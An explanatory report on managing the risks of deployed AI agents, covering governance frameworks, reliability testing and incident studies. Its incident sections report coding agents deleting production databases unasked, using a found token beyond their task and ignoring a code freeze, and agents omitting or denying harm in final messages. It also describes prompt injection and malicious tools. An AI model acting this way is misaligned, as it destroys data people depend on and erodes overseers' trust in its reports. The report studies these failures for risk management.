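# Managing the risks of deployed AI agents, from design to incident response

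## What AI agents are and who manages their risks

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan several steps towards a goal and acts through tools. A tool is a function, such as a database query, a web search or a payment, that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent into use, whether it built the agent itself or bought it from a vendor. A vendor is an outside supplier of the model, the platform, a tool or the finished product.

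AI agents have no consensus definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA instead describes the features they have in common. They plan, decide and act with some degree of independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Software agents that follow fixed rules are much older, and the framework does not cover them.

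Our running example is an invented online shop. Its agent reads customers' complaints and either proposes a refund to a member of staff or pays the refund itself. It handles about 400 refunds a day, averaging $80 each, or $32,000 a day and a little under $12 million a year. These figures are illustrative, and we use them only to estimate the cost of a mistake.

### How an agent works

The central part of an agent is the model, which takes in text and generates the next step. Written instructions define the model's role. In the shop's case, they cover the returns policy and when to turn to staff. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or from company records, such as a customer's previous complaints. The shop's agent has tools for looking up orders, checking deliveries, issuing refunds and sending emails. Engineers also add controls (limits on access, automatic checks, points where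 a person must approve) and a log of what the agent did.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The surrounding software sends the model the complaint, its instructions and a list of available tools. The model generates a short plan and a first tool call to look up the order. Ordinary code executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The order record shows an $80 kettle delivered six days ago, so the model generates another call to check for an earlier refund on the order. This loop of planning, acting and reading results continues until the model generates a final action, either a refund or a note to staff.

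The model produces only text. The surrounding code turns that text into a payment, and the same code can block the payment, whatever the model outputs. Mistakes also carry over from one step of the loop to the next. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that generates a false stock figure at one step and then orders far too much or too little at the next. If the shop's agent misreads one kettle as two, every later step uses the wrong number.

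### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the set of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself what to do between points where a person is involved. It depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how often a person steps in, from approving every action to auditing the record afterwards.

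IMDA illustrates the difference between action-space and autonomy with software engineering agents. One agent can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. Another browses, writes code, tests it and deploys it independently. Both have a large action-space, but only the second has much autonomy. A third agent can search and read any file it chooses to diagnose a fault but cannot change anything, so it has much autonomy and a small action-space.

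The shop could give two versions of its refund agent the same tools and let both issue refunds of up to $200. One version prepares each refund and waits for an employee to approve it, while the other pays at once. They have the same action-space but different autonomy. If the shop then cut the second version's limit to $20, its autonomy would not change, but the largest single refund it could issue would be a tenth of the size.

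The distinction is useful because a deployer can adjust each of the two separately. IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that make a failure more severe, and autonomy among those that make one more likely. The two are harder to separate in practice. If the employee approves every refund without looking, the cautious version of the agent has more autonomy than its design document shows. Action-space can also be hard to define, since a computer-use agent, whose main tool is a whole computer and browser, can do nearly anything a person could do on the same computer.

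### Why agents strain older practice

Long before agents existed, companies managed software risk on three assumptions: the same input gives the same output, changes arrive as separate events that someone can inspect, and every component has an owner. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) sets out these assumptions in an analysis of modelled rather than real teams. Agents strain this practice because they act, so a mistake can move money out of an account before anyone has looked. Their behaviour also varies between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models five times on each task and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it consistently, even with random sampling switched off wherever the vendor allowed it. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, since it assembles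 its own sequence of tool calls in response to whatever a customer writes or a database returns. IMDA therefore treats testing before release as a baseline and relies on monitoring to catch what the tests miss.

### The risk function and the three lines

The risk function is the staff who assess and challenge the risks others in the organisation take. It includes specialists in operational risk, technology risk, security and compliance. In its July 2026 *Statements of Position*, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, divides enterprise risk management into five activities: identifying, assessing, managing, monitoring and reporting risks. For the refund agent, that means working out what could go wrong (a double payment, a payment to a fraudster, a refusal to someone legally entitled to a refund), estimating how often each problem would happen and how serious it would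 be, setting limits, checking whether the limits hold, and reporting to senior management.

Risk staff share this work with others, usually under a division of labour called the three lines. The first line takes and owns the risk, the second independently challenges it, and the third audits both. At the shop, the first line is the head of customer service who wanted the agent and the engineers who built it. The second is the risk function. The third is internal audit, which answers to the board so that managers cannot pressure it to change its findings.

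The three lines model came out of financial services. By 2003 the UK's financial regulator had noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026* by Protecht, which sells risk-management software. The IIA published its own version in 2013 and dropped the word "defense" in a later paper (IIA, 2020). *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that the July 2026 statement replaced that paper but kept its core structure, in which management owns and manages risk, specialists support and challenge management, and auditors give independent assurance without making management's decisions.

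In its 2020 paper, the IIA wrote that responsibility for managing risk stays with the first line, even where the law requires an independent risk function. The head of customer service therefore remains responsible if the refund agent pays out wrongly, even if the risk team approved the agent. The IIA also warned against reading the numbering of the lines as a sequence, because all three roles operate at the same time. The model does not require a company to build an agent first, review it second and audit it third.

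The lines describe roles, and a department often has roles in more than one line. The IIA's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy Between Internal Audit and Risk Management* reports a survey in which roughly 32% of internal audit leaders had at least some second-line involvement. The model's purpose is also in some doubt. GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* gives its author's recollection that IIA leaders told him they meant the 2013 version to explain internal audit's place, and did not intend organisations to adopt it as a governance framework.

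Writers on agents have nevertheless borrowed the three lines of defence model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assigns the lines to builders, independent agent-risk staff and auditors. IMDA's example divides responsibilities more loosely, among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, with no separate role for independent risk staff or auditors. However, one of IMDA's case studies, from PwC Singapore, includes a technology risk team that helps assess the agent and advises on controls.

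### How risk management differs from security and testing

Security staff belong to the risk function, but security is the narrower discipline because it deals with people who want the system to fail. A security specialist would ask whether a customer could get the refund agent to follow an instruction hidden in a complaint, such as "refund the full order and close the case". Working through such attacks step by step is called threat modelling, and IMDA treats it as an input to risk assessment. But many losses happen without an attacker. For example, a customer who sends the same honest complaint by email and by chat may get two refunds.

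Quality testing measures how well the agent performs. A team that tries each task several times can count the tasks the agent solves at least once, or the tasks it solves every time. A shop that pays real refunds should care about the second count. The two counts diverge quickly as attempts increase, which is why *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues for evaluating repeated runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts (99.999%), but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times.

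Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it completes the task, and then average the scores over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since staff can plan around a predictable failure. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. In the study's simulated customer service tasks, agents issued refunds and changed bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall.

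A test can also miss failures if it checks only the final result. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare, and grades the result and the process separately. In one example, two agents file the same bank dispute and leave identical records, but only one tells the customer that the bank requires written confirmation. US rules make that notice compulsory in this case. Across seven models and 840 runs, 69.3% of runs reached the right outcome but only 13.8% also followed the required process, so about four in five runs with the right outcome broke a rule.

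That figure depends on strict grading, since a run fails if it misses any requirement, however minor, and a language model does part of the judging. Yu and colleagues also say that failing their test does not establish a breach of the law. But the gap is too wide for strict grading alone to explain. Testing can still be useful, as CXBench is itself a test and caught these failures because people had first gone through the regulations and written down 53 requirements to check. Deciding which requirements count is work for compliance and risk staff, and without their input a test team will probably grade only the final record.

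Managing risk also means deciding whether the remaining errors are acceptable, which test results alone don't determine. Suppose tests show that the refund agent gets 1% of refunds wrong. At 400 refunds a day, that is four errors, and if each is a full $80 paid in error, the shop loses $320 a day, or about $117,000 a year. The shop then has to ask whether an approval step would cost more than it saves, and whether the errors would happen a few at a time or all at once. One changed price field in the order database could make all 400 refunds in a day wrong, a risk that can't be seen from an average error rate.

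Residual risk is the risk left after the shop has put its controls in place, and a named person has to accept it. IMDA says some risk will always remain, and leaves each organisation to judge whether the level is tolerable.

### The lifecycle

These judgements come up at every stage of an agent's life. The shop first chooses a use, such as refunds rather than supplier contracts. During design, it decides the agent's tools, permissions and approval points. It then tests the agent on past complaints and releases it to customers, perhaps only a few at first. Operation lasts longest and includes every later change to the model, instructions or tools. Retirement is the easiest stage to forget. If the shop abandons an agent that can still issue refunds, nobody is managing that risk. IMDA advises keeping a central register of agents' identities partly so that someone can remove the ones no longer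 in use.

To manage the risks of statistical models, banks have for years kept an inventory, set development standards, had independent staff validate each model, and monitored it in use. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that this process transfers well to agents in any field, though risk has to be measured differently. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say that the general AI risk guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the international body ISO provides strong foundations but is less specific about tool use, memory and multi-step execution. They call for a lifecycle framework made for agents. One of them co-founded a company that sells agent monitoring, as the paper discloses. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes such a framework, in which an agent must pass a gate at the end of each phase,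 but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated it empirically.

IMDA's framework is the most developed of these for deployers. Version 1.5, from May 2026, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and has four parts. The first, "Assess and bound the risks upfront", covers the choice of use and the limits on the agent. The second, "Make humans meaningfully accountable", covers human approval and how responsibility is divided within the organisation and with vendors. The third covers technical controls, from design and testing to monitoring and change control. The fourth covers what users need to know and which skills they need to keep. IMDA intends deployers to repeat all four parts, so that they revisit the original risk assessment when an anomaly occurs in operation. The framework's case studies, in which companies describe arrangements they chose for themselves, are good evidence of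 what deployers do but much weaker evidence of what prevents failures.

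## What recorded incidents show about the causes of failure

Records of real failures can show what caused them, but the people who write the records often have a stake in who gets blamed. The PocketOS case of April 2026 is useful because the customer and its vendor both published detailed accounts, and the accounts disagree.

### PocketOS, April 2026

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The database held the live data its customers relied on. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. About 30 hours later, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened step by step in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data.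 It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where engineers test changes away from live data. It ran into a credential mismatch, a login problem, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data. Railway's system carried out the agent's single delete call without a confirmation step, and nine seconds later the database and the backups attached to the volume were gone.

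Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. By about the end of that period, Crane had the firms working again from a three-month-old backup, but all newer data was missing. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

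Each step depended on a decision that someone had made earlier:

| What happened | Earlier decision that made it possible | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to fix a login problem by deleting storage | Relying on written instructions to prevent destructive commands | PocketOS and Cursor |
| The agent found a working token | Keeping a long-lived token in a file the agent could read | PocketOS |
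| The token worked on production data | Making account-wide access the easiest kind to create, and using such a token without checking its reach | Railway and PocketOS |
| One call deleted the database at once | Leaving the dashboard's 48-hour undo out of the API | Railway |
| The backups disappeared too | Letting the deletion of a volume cover its backups, and keeping no recent copy elsewhere | Railway and PocketOS |

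Crane and Railway disagree about the token and the backups. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to certain operations or environments. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, though he concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. He also writes that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the delete call only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery suggests he is right that the data survived somewhere, but nobody could produce it for two days, so it was little help to the rental firm while customers were at the counter.

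One cause was the model's poor decision to delete storage to fix a login problem. But a token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the deletion whatever the model generated. The 48-hour undo, which Railway has since added to its API, would probably have reduced the loss to a short interruption.

### Replit and Kiro

A failure with a similar structure had occurred nine months earlier at Replit, which sells a coding agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted the production database of a customer, SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent's development work and the live site shared one database, and the agent had credentials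 for it, so the user's instruction was the only safeguard against deletion.

The third case involves Amazon's coding agent Kiro, and the dispute is over how to classify the cause. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report. Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon describes an "extremely limited event" that affected one service, a tool for viewing cloud costs, and denies the newspaper's claim of a second event. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", because an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

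Both accounts can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action that a badly configured role then allows. Amazon is right that the same role would have been dangerous with any other tool or with a person using it. But the agent may still have mattered, because an engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon's remedy was to require peer review for access to production systems.

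### Testing a blamed cause

Each of these events happened once, so nobody can tell from the event alone how much the blamed cause mattered. Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI to test this. It rebuilds a reported incident offline with invented data, then makes a second copy, the matched control, that lacks only the blamed hazard. Models attempt the same task several times in each copy. AI agents do most of the building, a model from a different vendor reviews each build, and ordinary code checks the final files and records to decide whether harm occurred.

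ROGUE-AI treats an incident report as a causal claim with five parts: a task *T*, an environment *E*, a hazard *H*, an action *a*\* and a harm *h*. In the Replit replication, the task is to fix a bug in a demo application, and the environment is a code repository under a freeze. The hazard is a set of automated tests that uses the production database. The action is running those tests, and the harm is the loss of live records. For a given model *M*, the effect of the hazard is

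τ_M = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenters put the hazard in place, and the second is the probability when they remove it. The "do" marks that they set the hazard themselves. Simply comparing companies that share databases with companies that don't could have mixed in other causes of harm, because the first group might also have been careless in other ways. The report's claim holds for a model if τ_M is above zero. Across all the replications, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (18%) and in 1 of 549 without it (0.2%), so the estimated effect is about 18 percentage points.

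The comparison is fair only if the two copies differ in nothing else. In the Replit control, the tests use a temporary database, and the freeze, the bug and the user's request stay the same. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix, as any engineer would, wipes 1,206 live records in the incident copy and none in the control. Before any real trial, a deliberately reckless script must cause harm in the incident copy and none in the control.

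### What the replications found

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of incidents first published between January 2025 and October 2026 and, after checking them, kept 199 in which an action the agent chose had caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. Because the replications recreate situations that had already gone wrong at least once, these rates don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary work.

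Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of their 108 replications. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 of them, or 53%. A later round of diagnosis added 39 more. In 23 of these, including a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer of $441,000, older or weaker models caused the harm without any change to the replication, so those reports describe errors that the five newer models didn't make. The other 16 produced the harm after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail. The remaining 12, including a version of the Kiro deletion, never did, mostly because the reports leave out what led the agent to the harmful step.

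An agent's surroundings strongly affect how often it causes harm, though a better model also helps. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. The 2% comes from five models of roughly the same generation, so it may understate how much the choice of model matters. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Wang and colleagues tested separately, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set.

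In the Replit case, the average hides differences between models. The five models together wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in none of 60 repeated sessions. When Wang and colleagues ran the case in two commercial coding products, both agents stopped to ask for permission. A supported replication therefore shows that the blamed hazard can cause the harm today, but not what happened inside the original company, whose logs the researchers never saw.

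### Harm without an attacker

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused real-world harm, and 62 of those had no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database (23 of the 72), and taking a high-impact step without the check a human process would require (21). In one case, an AI personal assistant compressed its record of a long conversation and lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions but not make them. It then deleted more than 200 emails.

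Security researchers mostly study prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text the agent reads. These made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm. Similarly, in the replications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions that contained untrusted instructions, but it caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker.

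Attackers are still a serious concern. When the agent installed or used a malicious component, such as a tool that secretly copied outgoing mail to someone else, the five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, more than for any other cause. For the online shop, a review that only looked for hidden instructions in complaints would miss both a malicious tool and a test refund sent through the live payment system.

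### Warnings that name the hazard

To find out why the agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues changed one element at a time. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replications in which it had most often caused harm, which it did in 85% to 98% of sessions. The most effective change was adding a note after every tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests delete the production database. Harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other models.

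The improvement depended on the note's wording and didn't come from the interruption alone, since a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left the harm rate at 83% to 98%. Stating the fact without its consequence left it at 58% to 82%. Repeating the user's rule left it at 67% to 80%, which fits what happened at Replit and PocketOS, where written rules also failed. Adding a safe way to do the task helped little unless the task description mentioned it.

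These results suggest that many agents fail because they don't connect an ordinary step with its effect. Wang and colleagues examined transcripts of 164 harmful sessions from two models. The agent's text never mentioned the hazard before the harmful action, although an earlier tool output had shown it in 64 of the sessions. But ignorance doesn't explain every failure. In a separate test that reran the harmful step with a warning directly before it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept taking the step in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions.

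To write a warning, somebody also has to know about the hazard in advance. Wang and colleagues knew what to warn about because each incident had already happened. Crane didn't know that the token could delete a volume, so he could not have warned the agent about it.

Controls outside the model don't depend on it heeding a warning. With defences taken from the incident reports or vendors' fixes, the five models caused harm in 1% to 7% of sessions. No harm occurred when a simulated user had to confirm actions, but that user approved only what the task required, which real staff may not do. GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234), while the other four models finished a larger share with it.

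### Why catalogues cannot give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. The shop can calculate this rate for its refund agent because it knows the agent handles about 146,000 refunds a year. If one disastrous refund reached the news, a public catalogue would record that refund but not the other 145,999.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) merges 602 candidate reports into 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. In 336 of these, a system built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of the 336 (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues are explicit that this is not the probability that an agent causes harm. The percentage depends mainly on how many demonstrations researchers publish, because across the full registry only 5 of 285 vulnerability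 disclosures and research demonstrations involved actual harm, compared with 179 of 202 field attacks and accidental failures. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%.

Among the 336 records, harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents and 8% of those involving agents that needed approval, but this difference is weak evidence that approval prevents harm because the two groups contain different kinds of records. The approval group has only two records of field attacks or accidental failures, compared with 33 in the fully autonomous group. The rest of the approval group consists of disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. The sources also don't describe how controls performed in 390 of the 487 records, and news reports seldom cover controls that work.

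The two catalogues differ on the share of harm that involved no attacker. Wang and colleagues put it at 62 of 72 cases, or 86%. In the registry, accidental failures account for 34 of the 81 records in which a generative system acted and caused harm, or 42%. The catalogues cover different years and apply different rules; Wang and colleagues, for example, count attack campaigns described in threat reports separately. Both contain many accidental failures, but a deployer cannot use either to estimate what proportion to expect. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could affect what they collect and how they classify it.

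Wang and colleagues counted 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. The increase could have come from agents becoming more dangerous, companies using more of them, or journalists paying more attention, and the counts alone can't separate these causes.

### How reports mislead

Wang and colleagues checked their 253 records against the most detailed sources available. They confirmed 168 as written and corrected 76, nearly a third, usually for a wrong number, date or model name. Two more conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

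Such errors appeared in reports about PocketOS within days. One news report in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, lists the car rental software company under real estate. It also describes significant data loss without mentioning the recovery.

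A more serious error is to blame an agent for something a person did. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. Örn (2026) reported that day, in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing of the AI claim. The story spread anyway, for example in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, no AI was involved and a backup had failed, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. Even after TV4's correction, Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, put the broadcaster's explanation under the headline but still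 blamed an agent in the article itself.

An agent's own account of a failure is also unreliable. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, the model generated a list of rules it had broken, which Computing quoted. A model can generate a plausible explanation like this without any reliable record of what produced its earlier action. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final messages omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Investigators should rely instead on logs, permissions and the final state of the data.

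### What is unknown about the role of risk staff

The causes with the best evidence were in place before the agent acted. Someone had connected tests to a live database, or left a powerful token where an agent could read it. A reviewer could have found these hazards in advance, but a risk specialist might still have missed them. Crane's team had created the token and still misunderstood what it could do.

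Incident records can't show whether early review by risk staff prevents failures, because they rarely show who reviewed an agent or when. Wang and colleagues label each incident by its setting, cause, attacker and harm, among other features, but not by whether risk staff were involved. Kumar and colleagues record the controls that sources mention, but not the stage at which anyone assessed them. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions a risk review of the PocketOS agent, and a company that small may have had no separate risk staff. Catalogues of failures also leave out agents that never failed, whether risk staff reviewed them early or nobody reviewed them at all.

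## Does involving risk staff late cause failures?

Incident records can't settle whether involving risk staff late causes failures, so the claim depends on an argument about how projects go wrong. Consultancies often make this claim; Bain, for example, writes in a brief on AI projects that executives typically bring in risk leaders too late to shape the plan. There is fairly good evidence that somebody should look for hazards before an agent can act on live systems, but much weaker evidence that this person has to be a risk specialist or start at the first design meeting.

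### Four kinds of lateness

"Late" can mean four things, and each causes damage in a different way. In the mildest case, the builders finish the agent and then ask the risk staff to approve its release. Suppose the shop's engineers connected the refund agent to the payment system through an administrator's account because that was quickest. A reviewer who learns this a week before launch has no time to redesign the access, and can only approve, refuse or add a condition such as a daily limit. Bain observes that asking risk staff "Can we launch this?" pushes them either to ask more questions or to play it safe. If the shop has already announced a launch date, the reviewer will also feel pressure to accept a weak fix.

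A queue can also form at this point. If teams submit three new agents a week and two reviewers each finish one review a week, 26 agents will be waiting after six months, and the next team to join the queue will wait 13 weeks. Some teams will be tempted to launch without approval. Rich Isenberg, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, discusses such "shadow agents" in the firm's *Trust in the age of agents*, but he blames guardrails that teams can opt out of, not slow reviews. He gives no figures, so the link between queues and unapproved agents is plausible but unmeasured.

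In the second case, the agent is already paying refunds when risk staff first see it. By then it may have caused harm, and there may be no evidence of it. If the engineers logged only the amount of each refund, and not the complaint and order record behind it, nobody can work out which of last month's 12,000 refunds were wrong. Better logs would cover only refunds made after the engineers add them. Isenberg says the scariest failures are those a company cannot reconstruct. The shop may also have moved its refund staff to other work, which makes it harder to switch the agent off while someone investigates.

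Other companies first consult risk staff after an incident, so every company in this group has had one by definition. A survey of these companies would make late involvement appear to cause failures even if an earlier review would have changed nothing.

Finally, a review can be late even before launch if the company has already bought a vendor's product. After signing for a ready-made refund agent, the shop may discover that one permission covers every kind of payment, or that the vendor won't export the logs. It can't rewrite the vendor's software, and it has less bargaining power than it did before signing. In a second brief, on governing agents, Bain adds that vendors update models and tools on their own schedule, so an unannounced change can expose a buyer to a new weakness. The advice is sensible, but Bain gives no case in which a late vendor review led to a failure.

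### The argument for early involvement

The argument for bringing in risk staff during design has four premises:

1. Design decisions fix most of the harm an agent could do.
2. Those decisions cost more to change later.
3. Risk staff notice hazards that builders would miss, or enforce limits that builders would drop.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of the delay.

The case for involving risk staff early assumes that builders can't find and remove the same hazards themselves. If they could, a company would still need early review, but it wouldn't need risk staff to do it. The case also assumes that late changes are difficult. If they were easy to make, a careful review just before release would work nearly as well as one during design.

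### How much of the harm design decides

In the ROGUE-AI replications, removing the blamed hazard almost eliminated the harm. This is strong evidence that decisions made before an agent acts can matter a great deal. But those hazards came from known incidents, so the results don't show what share of all possible harm depends on design.

Hazards also arise after release, for example if an engineer gives the refund agent a new tool for issuing discount codes. Design determines much of the possible harm, but to say it determines most of it would be a guess.

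### What it costs to change a decision later

The classic evidence comes from Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which plots the relative cost of fixing an error against the phase in which a team finds it. In one version, a mistake in the requirements (the statement of what the software should do) costs 1 unit to fix if the team finds it immediately, 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. The cost rises about a hundredfold before delivery on large projects and less steeply on small ones.

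Boehm's data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced citations in the later literature, and nearly all led back to Boehm's book or related work. A NASA report listed nine earlier figures for the effect, but only Boehm's came from real projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples. Even so, software practitioners in a small survey by Menzies and colleagues agreed more with the claim that requirements errors cost most to fix in production than with any of the ten other "laws" listed.

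Menzies and colleagues then tested the effect on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. They looked for a steep rise, in which a fix in one phase takes more effort than the fixes in all earlier phases combined. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and the phases in which they introduced and removed each defect. To estimate the time per defect, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed.

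They found much smaller increases than Boehm's curve predicts. A typical requirements defect took 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in system testing. For design defects, the median rose from 11 minutes in design review to 14 in acceptance testing, when users try the software. The only statistically significant increase was for defects from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing (tests of small pieces of code).

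The statistical test was strict and fix times varied widely, so the study could have missed a real doubling, though it is very unlikely to have missed a fiftyfold rise. A more serious limit is that all 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a method with planning, personal reviews and peer inspections, and removed 44% of their defects before coding began. Late fixes may have been quick partly because these teams had already caught the worst problems. Menzies and colleagues make no claim about teams that work differently, and they have no data from after delivery. They also accept that the effect may persist in complex architectures such as an aircraft carrier, where the basic design may be too expensive to change late but engineers can keep revising the radar displays.

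Some parts of an agent are easy to change late, and others are hard. To cut the refund agent's limit from $200 to $20, an engineer changes one setting, which takes about as long in month six as on day one. Most of the agent's written instructions are just as easy to change. Replacing the administrator's account is harder, because the payment provider may not offer narrower access and the engineers might have to build a separate refund service. The agent itself may be a small, quick project, like the ones Menzies and colleagues studied, but it connects to older systems that other teams own. Boehm's warning about late changes seems the better guide for access, logging and contracts, though his numbers shouldn't be applied to agents.

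Neither study measures the harm a fault does while it remains in place, which for agents may matter more than the effort of repairing it. A fault found in testing wastes engineers' time, whereas PocketOS's customers lost a weekend of bookings because of a token with too many permissions, which is quick to restrict. Easy repairs are therefore a reason to worry less about finding a hazard the week before release instead of during design, but not about finding it after launch.

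### What risk staff add

The evidence is thinnest on whether risk staff notice or enforce things that builders would not. Bain reports that one bank added risk specialists to its product squads, the small teams that build each product, and got fewer hand-offs and faster delivery. Bain's one-sentence account doesn't name the bank or give figures. It also has no comparison group, so the squads might have sped up for some other reason. Bain doesn't report whether the squads' products failed less often, and it sells advice to companies considering such changes.

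In another of Bain's examples, an online bank gave its staff rapid compliance training and cheat sheets, after which noncompliant messages to customers and last-minute escalations fell sharply. This example is no better as evidence, but if Bain is right that the training and cheat sheets caused the drop, builders can learn to notice many problems without a specialist present.

Different specialists probably notice different hazards. A cloud engineer is more likely than an operational risk specialist to spot a token that can delete a database, and a compliance officer is more likely to know which notices the law requires. "Risk staff" is therefore too broad a category for a simple yes or no on whether involving them late causes failures. A company that sends the wrong specialist to the design meeting may gain very little.

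The case for enforcement is stronger, although it too lacks data. Builders may leave a known hazard in place to meet a deadline, and someone who doesn't share the deadline can insist on a fix. A specialist who joins the team may gradually come to feel the same deadline pressure. Bain's brief on agents recommends writing limits into the platform's code, so that they apply to every agent even if nobody remembers the policy. Someone still has to choose those limits and refuse exceptions, but that person doesn't have to attend every team's meetings.

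A company with many agent projects could test directly whether involving risk staff late causes failures. It could randomly assign comparable projects to get a risk specialist either from the design stage or only at release, and count the hazards found, hours of rework, days of delay and incidents. Even 20 or 30 projects would give better evidence on rework and delay than the example of one unnamed bank, though serious incidents might be too rare to compare.

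### Whether the gain exceeds the delay

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Let *C* be the extra cost of involving a specialist from the design stage, including any delay. Let *q* be the chance that the specialist finds a serious design fault the builders would have missed, *E* the cost of fixing it at once and *L* the cost of fixing it at release. If a reviewer at release would have found the same fault, early involvement pays when

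*q*(*L* − *E*) > *C*

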